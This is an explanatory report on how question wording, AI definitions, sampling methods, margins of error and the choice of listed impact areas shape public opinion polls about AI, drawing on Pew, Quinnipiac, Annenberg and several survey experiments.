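# How question wording shapes polls on AI's expected economic, cultural, environmental and existential impact

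## How an AI-impact poll is built and how wording effects are detected

Polling organisations regularly ask the public what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy, jobs, the arts, the environment and human survival. Policymakers and companies use the results, which often seem to contradict each other. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a research institute in Washington, found that 9% of US adults felt "more excited than concerned" about the increased use of AI in daily life. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Pew had got 10% when it asked its question in June 2025, so enthusiasm did not collapse between the two 2026 polls. The two organisations asked different questions and offered different answer options. This section explains how such gaps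 arise and how to tell them from real differences of opinion.

### The parts of a question

A poll question has up to four parts: an introduction, an object, a time span and a set of answer options. A question writer can change any of them, and a newspaper would still call the result "a poll on whether AI is good or bad".

The introduction is whatever the respondent reads or hears before the question. Quinnipiac's interviewers began their AI questions by describing AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks, such as creating text and images and making decisions. Pew's 2021 version opened with a sentence about computer programs that recognise speech or pictures, but Pew now asks the question without an introduction.

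The object of a question is what the respondent has to judge, and it is often narrower than the headline. Pew asks about the *increased use* of AI in daily life, and Quinnipiac asks about AI's effect on "your day-to-day life". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a national survey from the University of Pennsylvania, in which respondents judged AI's impact on the United States. Someone who finds a chatbot handy at home but expects mass layoffs could truthfully give Quinnipiac a positive answer and Annenberg a negative one.

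Time spans vary just as much. Annenberg asks about the next 10 years, and a separate Pew question on jobs covers the next 20. Quinnipiac's question uses only the word "will" and gives no time span, so each respondent chooses one. Pew's question about excitement and concern is about how respondents feel now.

Pollsters then choose which answers to offer. Pew offers three: more excited, more concerned, or equally both. It reverses the order of the first two for some respondents so that neither always has the advantage of coming first. Quinnipiac offers two, more good or more harm, and its interviewers recorded no opinion for 11% of people. Annenberg uses a five-step scale from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle, and reports "not sure" answers separately.

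### How a person arrives at an answer

To explain wording effects, survey researchers mostly start from the account in Tourangeau and Rasinski's *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988). In this account, the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and fits the judgement to one of the answers on offer. Tourangeau and Rasinski later developed the scheme with Lance Rips in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), which breaks each step down further, according to Effortmark's *Book review*. Interpreting a question, for instance, includes linking its key terms to concepts the respondent already has, and retrieval includes filling in missing details.

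Suppose Annenberg asks a bookkeeper about AI's impact on the country over ten years. She first has to decide what "AI" refers to, which might be the chatbot on her phone, a warehouse robot or a machine in a film. Next she recalls some of what she knows. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever is easiest to recall, which may be last night's news or the previous question. She then has to combine what she recalls, such as a useful chatbot and a worrying article about accountancy jobs, into a single judgment. If that judgment is "a bit of both" and the options are good and harm, she has to choose the closer one. She may also adjust her answer to agree with what she said earlier or to sound respectable.

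Researchers have done less to show that people actually follow these steps in this order. The scheme is most useful as a checklist of where wording can affect answers. A definition affects interpretation, an example in the question affects retrieval, and a missing middle option affects the last step. Tourangeau and Rasinski also expected most respondents to take the steps quickly and superficially, since they have little time and little at stake.

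An attitude can therefore be stable while the answers it produces vary. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Among those who answered both times, the correlation between their two answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some people will have changed their minds, but the correlation cannot separate those changes from noise. Individual answers varied much more than the overall share expecting a negative impact, which went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change within sampling error.

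At the extreme, some respondents have no existing opinion to recall. Around 1980, George Bishop, a public opinion researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the government should repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third gave a firm opinion, according to a University of Cincinnati (2019) news item. Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions, meaning views that people make up on the spot when asked.

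People who give opinions on an unfamiliar issue do not make them up at random. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked people in Britain about non-existent bills, and between 11% and 15% supported or opposed them. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents guess what the question means and answer that guess, drawing on party loyalties and current debates. These answers therefore carry some information, but much of it is about what the wording suggested to respondents.

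In Annenberg's summer wave, only 5% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI. But 19% told Quinnipiac that they knew "hardly anything" about it, and 83% of that group still chose between good and harm, most of them harm. These may still be real opinions, since a person can distrust a technology, or have lost work to it, without knowing how it functions. The risk that people make up an opinion on the spot is greater for narrow questions. In Annenberg's survey, 7% gave no view on AI's impact on jobs, against 26% on household utility costs and 30% on US competition with China, and some of those who did answer on China had probably not thought about it before. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that only 11% of the questions in a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 offered an "I don't know" option.

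### Samples, weights and the margin of error

A strange poll result can come from the sample rather than the wording, so the sample should be checked first. Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg all use probability samples, in which chance selects the participants. Pew draws home addresses from a national list and writes to them by post, and nobody can volunteer. Quinnipiac dials random landline and mobile numbers. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, often after seeing an online advertisement that promises a reward.

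Opt-in polls cost less, and research on AI relies heavily on them. Among 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues report the sampling method, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and used quotas or adjustments to better match the population, and 43% recruited online without either.

No sample mirrors the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If adults under 30 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. Annenberg weights by traits including age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits it uses, but it cannot correct for respondents who lied about those traits.

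With a probability sample one can calculate how far a result is likely to stray from the figure for the whole population. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. Pollsters normally publish the margin for *p* = 50%, where it is widest. Weighting some people more than others widens the margin further, because the sample then gives the precision of a smaller one. The design effect, *d*, measures this loss of precision and is a multiplier under the square root in the formula.

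Annenberg's summer 2026 survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. Without the design effect, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by √1.67, which is 1.29, gives about 3.5 points, in line with the ±3.48 that Annenberg published. The 1,320 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample. Subgroups have much larger margins of error. The survey included 213 adults under 30, and if the same design effect applies to them, their margin is nearly ±9 points.

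The margin of error covers only random sampling error, and other errors can be large. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that Pew asked 5,140 adults in its randomly recruited panel the same question a month later, with the same wording and format, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults wanted abortion to be illegal always or in all but special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. Because the wording was the same, it cannot explain these differences. If the two pollsters had phrased the Holocaust question even slightly differently, many readers would have attributed the 17-point gap to phrasing.

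Pew blames bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. They tend to give positive answers such as "yes" whatever the question, and a disproportionate number claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In a 2022 Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

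Software can now fill out online surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's survey methods, estimates that someone with five AI bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day that pay $1 each, could collect $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, so cheating there would bring in about $22.

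Pew runs a probability panel and so has an interest in this argument, but the replication's results support it regardless. Kennedy does not reject all opt-in polls. She says they can come close to probability polls on broad questions put to all adults, such as approval of the president, but go wrong on young adults and rare attitudes. Probability polls can also fail if the pollster weights them badly. An opt-in estimate of how many adults expect AI to reduce jobs therefore deserves some trust, since that view is common, while an opt-in estimate of how many people under 25 would welcome human extinction deserves very little.

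### Comparing polls and splitting ballots

Pew and Quinnipiac both used sound samples, and sampling error cannot explain their disagreement either. Margins of error shrink for shares well away from 50%, to about 1 point for Pew's 9% and 3 points for Quinnipiac's 34%, and the two results are 25 points apart. The most likely explanation is a difference in the questions themselves.

Two polls rarely differ in only one way. Their dates differ, and some opinions about AI change quickly. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose by about 12 points between late winter and early summer 2026, although the question was the same both times. Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to a live interviewer, while most of Pew's answered on a screen. The questions asked earlier in each poll also differ, and readers may be unable to check them. According to Pew's topline, the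 published table of exact wordings and results, Pew is holding back a question that falls between the two printed there.

Such comparisons are most useful when the polls agree. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five probability polls, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. Each pollster interviewed between 1,320 and 3,488 people between March and October 2026, and each used a different question. All five found more negative answers than positive ones, so that result does not depend on one phrasing. But the comparison alone cannot show which of the many differences between the polls affected the size of the negative lead.

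Researchers isolate the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which each respondent is randomly given one of two or more versions of a question. The groups come from the same sample and answer over the same period, and randomisation makes them alike, apart from chance, even in traits that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance allows, the wording is the cause. The same method can test anything else a researcher varies, including what comes before the question.

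Tourangeau and Rasinski report an experiment of this type that bears on pseudo-opinions. They asked about the Monetary Control Bill, a real but obscure measure, in three versions of a questionnaire. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before the question, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions and 8.8% when the inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. The block also lowered the share answering "don't know" from 62.5% in the neutral version to 55%. Respondents apparently assumed the bill was an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the question explained the issue.

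How big does a difference have to be before chance is an unlikely explanation? The two groups' errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ is:

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin on the difference. With weighted data, each of the two variance terms must also be multiplied by the design effect. The percentages in the Monetary Control Bill experiment match what groups of 80 people would produce. At that size, the 15-point difference between the inflation block and the neutral version has a standard error of 6.2 points and a margin of about 12, so even an effect that large only just exceeds the margin.

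Both groups contribute error, so the margin of error on a difference is larger than the margin on either share. For answers near 50%, the margin on the difference is as follows.

| People per version | Margin on the difference, simple random sample | Same, with a design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.9 points | ±17.9 points |
| 300 | ±8.0 points | ±10.3 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points | ±8.0 points |
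| 1,000 | ±4.4 points | ±5.7 points |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.0 points |

A researcher can also run a split-ballot experiment on an opt-in sample. Each version gets roughly the same number of bogus respondents, who don't read the question and so usually make a wording effect look smaller. They can create a false effect if "yes" means approval of AI in one version and disapproval in the other. The shares in each group are still poor estimates of national opinion, and the effect may be larger or smaller among people who never sign up for surveys.

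Small experiments can also miss or exaggerate real wording effects. Suppose a change of wording shifts answers by 5 points, and a researcher tests it on a simple random sample with 300 people per version. The experiment will miss the effect about three times in four. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 1,600 people per version, or about 2,600 with Annenberg's design effect. When the small experiment does reach significance, the observed difference has to be around 8 points or more, so the published figure will overstate the true one. "No significant difference" between groups of a few hundred is therefore weak evidence that the wording makes no difference.

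## Deciding what "AI" the question is about

The bookkeeper in the earlier example has to decide what "AI" covers before she can judge its impact on the country. A question writer can define the term for her, as Quinnipiac does, or ask about only one kind of AI, such as chatbots. Pew currently does neither in its question about excitement and concern, so respondents decide for themselves what "AI" means.

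### What people picture when nobody defines AI

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 members of its panel for the first type of AI that came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots in general or a brand such as ChatGPT. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and 3% search engines. Less than 0.5% thought first of driverless cars. About 4% expressed a negative view of AI instead of naming a technology.

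The term a question uses affects which technologies people include. In *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) randomly gave each of 2,000 Americans the term "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They left the term undefined and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Among people who got "AI", 64% ticked social robots and 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, but fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging, or Netflix and Amazon recommendations.

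The statistical tests in Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C* show that the term used in the question changed the share of people who ticked each of the ten technologies except social robots. People asked about "automation" ticked about one more item on average than people asked about "AI". Some boxes were left unticked out of haste, since only 68% of those asked about "robotics" ticked industrial robots, and people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer items.

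These percentages are out of date, and the list did not include chatbots. But the pattern probably still matters for polls on whether AI does good or harm. Someone who uses a translation app every week but doesn't count it as AI will leave that benefit out of her answer.

### Effects on oneself and effects on society

Two people can picture the same chatbot but judge different things if one is thinking of her own working day and the other of the labour market. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, reports a survey of 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 that looked for this difference. The firm asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement from the pollster Ipsos that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had pictured when answering.

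Most respondents had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined a futuristic AI unconnected to anything they used. Second Raven found a bigger divide in the effects people considered. Most spoke only of effects on individuals, such as finding information or saving time, and they agreed with the statement by 62% to 10%. The other 36% mentioned at least some effects on society, most often job losses, and they disagreed by 39% to 31%.

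Chance cannot explain the 31-point difference in agreement, because with groups of about 320 and 180 people, the margin of error is roughly 9 points. But Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. The study's design cannot support that conclusion, and neither can its numbers, since 31% of those who mentioned society still agreed.

The main problem is that Second Raven did not assign respondents to think about society or about themselves. People who follow the news closely may both distrust AI and talk about the labour market, without either causing the other. Respondents also gave their reasons after their answers. Someone who has just disagreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and must then explain why to an interviewer, will probably mention job losses whether or not he had them in mind when he answered, while someone who agreed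 has no need to mention society. Second Raven also has an interest in the result, because it recommends AI interviews as the remedy for the confusion it describes. Its 50% to 20% split is far from the 42% to 41% it quotes from Ipsos for 2025, so the firm did not reproduce the poll it set out to explain.

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at Ohio State University and the University of Houston on whether an AI interviewer could influence people's answers. In December 2024, the researchers recruited 2,243 people from an opt-in platform and asked them about immigration and tariffs, not AI. Some respondents answered only closed questions, which have fixed answer options. Others also had an AI interview before or after those questions, or got a plain written follow-up asking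 why they held their position. Everyone answered the same closed questions again later in the survey.

People who had explained their first answer to an AI interviewer were more likely to change it than people who had answered only closed questions, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 points on tariffs. The changes tended towards the ends of the scale, though the average shift was tiny, at about 0.06 of a step on a seven-point scale for immigration and 0.05 for tariffs. The plain written follow-up also raised the share of changed answers, by 6 points on immigration and by a statistically uncertain 3 points on tariffs. One of the researchers works for CloudResearch, which makes the interviewing platform, but the company probably would not have wanted this finding.

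This problem doesn't affect Second Raven's 50% and 20%, because respondents answered the statement before the interview. The 36% is less certain. Austin and colleagues found that an AI interviewer drew out about 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration, and 0.63 more on tariffs, than the written follow-up did. A more persistent interviewer would presumably have got more of Second Raven's respondents to mention society. Supporters of tariffs also gave different reasons depending on the order. They were more likely to cite domestic production if the interview came after the closed question, and job protection if it came before. Second Raven could have held its interviews first, so that nobody had an answer to defend. But in the experiment, an interview beforehand moved answers on immigration by about a third of a step towards letting undocumented immigrants stay.

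A pollster can specify in the question which perspective people should answer from, instead of guessing which one they used. Pew did this in February 2026, when it asked the same 5,119 people about AI's impact over the next 20 years, once "on society" and once "on you, personally". Gottfried and colleagues report the answers.

| Impact over the next 20 years | On society | On you, personally |
|---|---|---|
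| Very positive | 4% | 6% |
| Somewhat positive | 12% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 19% |
| Very negative | 20% | 12% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

Combining the two positive and the two negative answers gives 16% positive and 40% negative for society, against 23% and 31% for the respondent personally. The net score (positive minus negative) is −24 for society and −8 for oneself. This is better evidence than Second Raven's that the frame matters, because Pew used a probability sample and asked the same people both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the gap. One weakness is that Pew's topline shows no randomisation of the order of these two questions, although it does for a pair on regulation in the same survey. People who had just given a negative answer about society may have looked for a contrast when asked about themselves.

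Pew's gap is also much smaller than Second Raven's. Asking about oneself instead of society raised Pew's net score by 16 points, while the net scores of Second Raven's groups were 60 points apart, at +52 and −8. Part of the difference between the two gaps must come from the questions, since a 20-year forecast of one's own life includes the risk of losing a job, and a statement about today's products and services does not. But the larger part may well come from letting respondents sort themselves into groups after answering. Pew's personal question still produced more negative answers than positive ones.

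### Naming one kind of AI

Asking about a particular use of AI can change the result much more than either of these frames. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, based on a November 2021 survey, found that 18% of US adults were more excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 37% were more concerned than excited. Of the same people, 57% said they would be very or somewhat excited about AI that could do household chores, and 9% said so about AI that could make important life decisions for people. More were excited than concerned about AI that could do repetitive workplace tasks (46% to 26%), but fewer were excited than concerned about AI that could handle customer service calls (27% to 47%). They were almost evenly split on AI that could diagnose medical problems.

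A pollster in 2021 could have used honest data to produce a cheerful headline by asking about chores or an alarming one by asking about life decisions, so no single figure from that list represents the public's overall view of AI.

The 2026 survey has a similar contrast. Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their productivity, and 61% said they help while 9% said they hurt. Those are roughly 30% and 5% of all adults, a far more positive result than AI got for its personal impact over 20 years. Only users answered, and people who find chatbots useless tend not to become users. Still, 30% is more than the 23% who gave a positive answer about AI's long-term effect on them, so many who reported a benefit must have answered that question differently.

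Naming a more powerful kind of AI in a question appears to lower support for developing it. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform typical humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Average support for the advanced kind was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.04. The same people answered both questions, without random assignment, so question order may have contributed to the difference.

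### Changing only the label

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether answers also change when the same technology is given a different name. They ran two experiments on opt-in samples that were more than three-quarters British. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no further information about the system.

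People credited "artificial intelligence" with more human-like qualities than most of the other labels, and with more ability than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning". "Computer program" seemed more familiar and easier to control. The choice of label accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed. When people were asked whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, their answers for "artificial intelligence" did not differ detectably from those for any other label. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison led people to treat every label as "not a human".

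In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system either assigned a man maintenance work in a factory or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Six groups each saw a different label for the system, and a seventh read about a human manager instead. Across the two versions of the story, people rated decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted decisions by either of these, or by a "robot", more. But the label showed no effect on a seven-item scale measuring whether people thought the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any label when the task was evaluating calls and the worst when it was assigning maintenance, so a pollster cannot assume that one label will get better ratings than another for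 every task.

The experiment also repeated part of an earlier study, which had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager for assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when the story used "computer program" or "robot". They found significantly less trust in the machine when it used "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "sophisticated statistical model" or even the original "algorithm". The contrast is striking but fragile, because seven versions of two stories leave about 45 people in each combination, and with groups that small one label can reach significance while another misses it by chance.

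Zhang and Dafoe found no effect of the label in a question much closer to an ordinary poll. They randomly asked people whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together "require careful management". Across all versions, about 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between versions were small enough to be chance. Their other experiment had shown that respondents do distinguish AI from robotics, so the label probably made no difference here because hardly anyone objects to careful management of anything. Wording effects are hard to detect with a statement that nearly everyone accepts. Both studies also predate ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" may have gained or lost associations since then.

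### Describing AI in human terms

Definitions of AI often use words for human abilities. Quinnipiac's interviewers mention decision-making, and Monmouth University has used the phrase "computers that can think for themselves". Critics worry that such language makes people overestimate what the systems can do.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the worry with 815 US residents from an opt-in platform. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and then answered questions on the same topics. Most participants read about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers prepared two versions of the excerpts for each technology, with the same content. For example, one version described how models "think and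 make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on whether AI is good or bad for society, who is responsible when it causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they pooled the two technologies, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

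A null result means little if no text could have changed the participants' answers, so 97 of the 815 instead read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became clearly less positive about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. This group had no comparison group of its own, but the shift suggests that the questions could detect a change. The claims a text makes about AI apparently matter more than whether it describes AI with verbs normally used for people.

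The finding only partly reassures question writers, because both versions named the technology plainly and explained it at length. A poll may give respondents only a one-sentence definition, and there the phrase "think for themselves" could change what they are judging. It could lead them to exclude their spam filters and include robots from films. Hou and colleagues did not test this, and they also leave open the possibility that human-like language has a slow effect over years of exposure.

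### Pew's change of definition

Pew's question about excitement and concern is probably the most quoted trend in American opinion on AI, but its first result came from a different wording. In 2021 the question defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about their increased use. From December 2022 Pew dropped "computer programs" and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". It moved the definition to a separate question about how much people had heard of AI, which comes directly before the one on excitement and concern in the topline from Pew Research Center (2023). By February 2026 Pew had removed the definition from that question too.

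| Survey | Object of the question | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | "artificial intelligence computer programs" | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | same | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | same | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | same | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | same | 9% | 37% | 52% |

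A footnote in Pew Research Center's 2026 topline gives the 2021 wording in full. The chart most readers will see, "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time", puts all six results in one series, and its note mentions only that people who did not answer are left out.

The change in wording does not threaten the main finding. Concern rose by 1 point when the wording changed and by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the wording stayed the same. Those months followed ChatGPT's release, and a real change of opinion is by far the best explanation for the larger rise. Nobody can say how much the new wording contributed to the small changes between 2021 and 2022. Langer and colleagues' results suggest that "computer programs" may have made AI sound more familiar and controllable. If so, dropping the phrase could have raised reported concern even as actual concern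 fell slightly. The 3-point fall in excitement could also come from the wording, from opinion or from both. It is safest to start the trend in December 2022, which makes the rise in concern 14 points, from 38% to 52%, instead of 15.

The share of people who said they had heard "a lot" about AI barely changed when the question dropped its definition, from 47% in June 2025 to 48% in February 2026. But recalling whether one has heard of AI is easier than judging it, so an awareness question is a weak guide to how a definition affects opinions about good and harm. A direct test would split the ballot and include a definition in only one version of a question on good and harm. None of the experiments by Zhang and Dafoe, Langer and colleagues, or Hou and colleagues did this. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey study whose results also depend on the definition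 it gave participants, recommends that researchers vary definitions systematically.

### The practical choices and their costs

Leaving AI undefined is easy, and it measures people's reaction to the word as they meet it in the news. But the word's meaning changes over time. Pew has kept its wording since 2022, yet a respondent who thought of a robot then may think of ChatGPT now, and part of any trend may reflect that switch. An open question about what came to mind helps track this change if it comes at the end of the survey, where it cannot affect other answers, though someone then has to sort thousands of written replies into categories.

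A definition gives respondents the same starting point, but its examples influence which benefits and dangers they consider, and those examples become outdated. Speech and picture recognition were reasonable examples in 2021, but a definition that still relied on them in 2026 would omit chatbots, which are what people most often think of first. Zhang and Dafoe kept any one example from dominating the overall result by showing each respondent five applications drawn at random from a list of 14. That gives 2,002 possible sets, about as many as there were respondents, so hardly any two people answered exactly the same question, and a newspaper cannot print the wording in one line.

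Questions that name a specific kind of AI get the clearest answers, and they are the right choice when a poll will inform a decision on chatbots in schools or facial recognition by police. But covering the field this way takes many questions, and the answers together don't show what people think of AI as a whole.

Whichever of these a pollster chooses, the question should also specify whether it is about society or the respondent personally. This takes only a few words, and Pew's results show that the choice between the two can change the net score by 16 points. A pollster who asks about both should randomise the order.

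A pollster who wants to improve the wording of a long-running question has to either give up some comparability or pay for a split-ballot experiment with the old and new versions. With a sample the size of Pew's in February 2026, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be about 3 points, so the experiment could reveal a large wording effect but not rule out a small one.

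## Choosing which effects to list: economy, jobs, culture, environment

Pollsters have to choose which of AI's effects to ask about. Many use a battery, a set of items that share one question stem and one answer scale. In 2026, for example, Annenberg asked people what type of impact they thought AI would have over the next 10 years on "each of the following", a list of areas that included the economy and the creative arts. Respondents rated each area on a five-step scale from "very positive" to "very negative".

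Batteries save time because the stem only has to be read once. They also make areas easy to compare. The same people answer every item on the same scale, so if they rate medicine far above privacy, the reason must lie in the two areas, their labels or their places in the list. But the pollster chooses the list, and each area takes up one line whether respondents worry about it daily or have never considered it. The list can also remind respondents of effects they wouldn't have thought of themselves. A woman who has never connected AI with her electricity bill will do so when she reads "household utility costs".

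### Annenberg's 13 areas

Annenberg asked about seven areas in February and March 2026 and about six others in June and July. It calculated the net scores from unrounded figures. The remaining respondents, who are not shown in the table, answered "equal".

| Wave | Area | Positive | Negative | Not sure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar | Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | 10% | +41 |
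| Feb–Mar | Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | 17% | −7 |
| Feb–Mar | The economy | 19% | 38% | 17% | −19 |
| Feb–Mar | The creative arts | 22% | 43% | 10% | −21 |
| Feb–Mar | Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | 26% | −24 |
| Feb–Mar | Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | 14% | −31 |
| Feb–Mar | U.S. competition with China | 5% | 43% | 30% | −38 |
| Jun–Jul | Education and skill-development | 29% | 40% | 7% | −11 |
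| Jun–Jul | Environmental protection and sustainability | 15% | 48% | 15% | −33 |
| Jun–Jul | Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% | 9% | −39 |
| Jun–Jul | Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | 7% | −47 |
| Jun–Jul | Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | 12% | −50 |
| Jun–Jul | Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | 8% | −63 |

Annenberg's topline warns readers not to treat the 13 areas as a single ranking, because they come from two waves. Its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), nevertheless calls privacy the worst-rated of the 13. That is probably right, since privacy scores 25 points below the lowest area from the spring. Smaller gaps are another matter. With a positive share *p*, a negative share *q* and a design effect *d*, the margin of error on a net score is:

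margin = 1.96 × √( *d* × ( *p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)² ) / *n* )

This gives about ±6 points for education and ±5 for government services. If the two waves are treated as separate samples, the margin on the difference between the two areas is about 8 points. The observed difference is 4 points, so the results don't show which area the public views more favourably.

The press release also concludes that the areas closest to people's own lives have the most negative scores, but the results fit this only loosely. Competition with China, which few people encounter at home, scores −38, while utility costs, which every household pays, score −24.

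### How the list sets the average

If a journalist averages a battery to get one number, that number depends on which areas the pollster listed. All 13 areas average about −26. If the pollster had room for only four, a list of medical research, government services, education and the economy would average about +1, which could be reported as a divided public. A list of jobs, privacy, children's safety and the accuracy of online news would average about −50. A careful pollster could defend either list, but their averages are 51 points apart even though respondents' answers are the same in both cases.

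Those two lists are the extremes. Of the 715 possible lists of four from the 13 areas, only two have a positive average, and both include medical research. So the choice of areas hardly affects whether the average is negative, but it greatly affects how negative it is.

Annenberg's own survey shows how the choice of areas could mislead someone by accident. The share expecting a negative impact on the country overall barely changed between spring and summer, but the seven areas listed in spring average −14 and the six listed in summer average −40. A reader who compared only those averages would think that opinion had become much more negative in four months.

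Another problem with the average is that it weights every item equally. Privacy, children's safety and news accuracy all concern online harms, so that theme counts three times. Merging them into one item with their mean score would raise the overall average from −26 to −22. Nobody asked respondents how much each area matters to them, and a person could reasonably think that curing diseases outweighs all the rest.

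Some lists lean one way because of who commissioned them. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, covers 14 areas. Six concern energy prices, electric bills, water, air or the climate, and none concerns medicine, science or education. All 14 scores are negative. The list suits a campaign that wants to know which complaints about AI voters share, but it is a poor way to judge what the public expects of AI as a whole.

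A list can be slanted without any such motive. In October 2023, Elon University in North Carolina had Ipsos ask 1,021 US adults about AI's impact on 15 areas of life by 2040. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports that the university also asked a non-random group of roughly 250 technology experts about these areas and some others. The public's list omitted transport, shopping and economic performance, which were among the five areas the experts rated most positively. It also omitted warfare, which they rated very negatively. The poll therefore doesn't show how the public would have rated these four areas.

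### Similar labels and unclear ones

Two similar-sounding items in Annenberg's survey had very different net scores, −19 for "the economy" and −47 for "employment and jobs." The items come from different waves, so the comparison is imperfect. Blue Rose Research had both subjects in one list and found a wider gap, with −9 for the US economy and −49 for the number of US jobs. Respondents evidently think an economy can do fairly well while employing fewer people. A news story based only on the economy item would make the public look far less worried about work than it is.

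Elon's 2023 list, used here to test wording rather than to show current opinion, contains an even sharper contrast between two items about work in the same block of five. For "people's opportunities for employment", which is about getting a job, 10% expected a more positive than negative impact and 55% expected the reverse. For "people's day-to-day work tasks and activities", which is about what a job is like, the figures were 31% and 29%.

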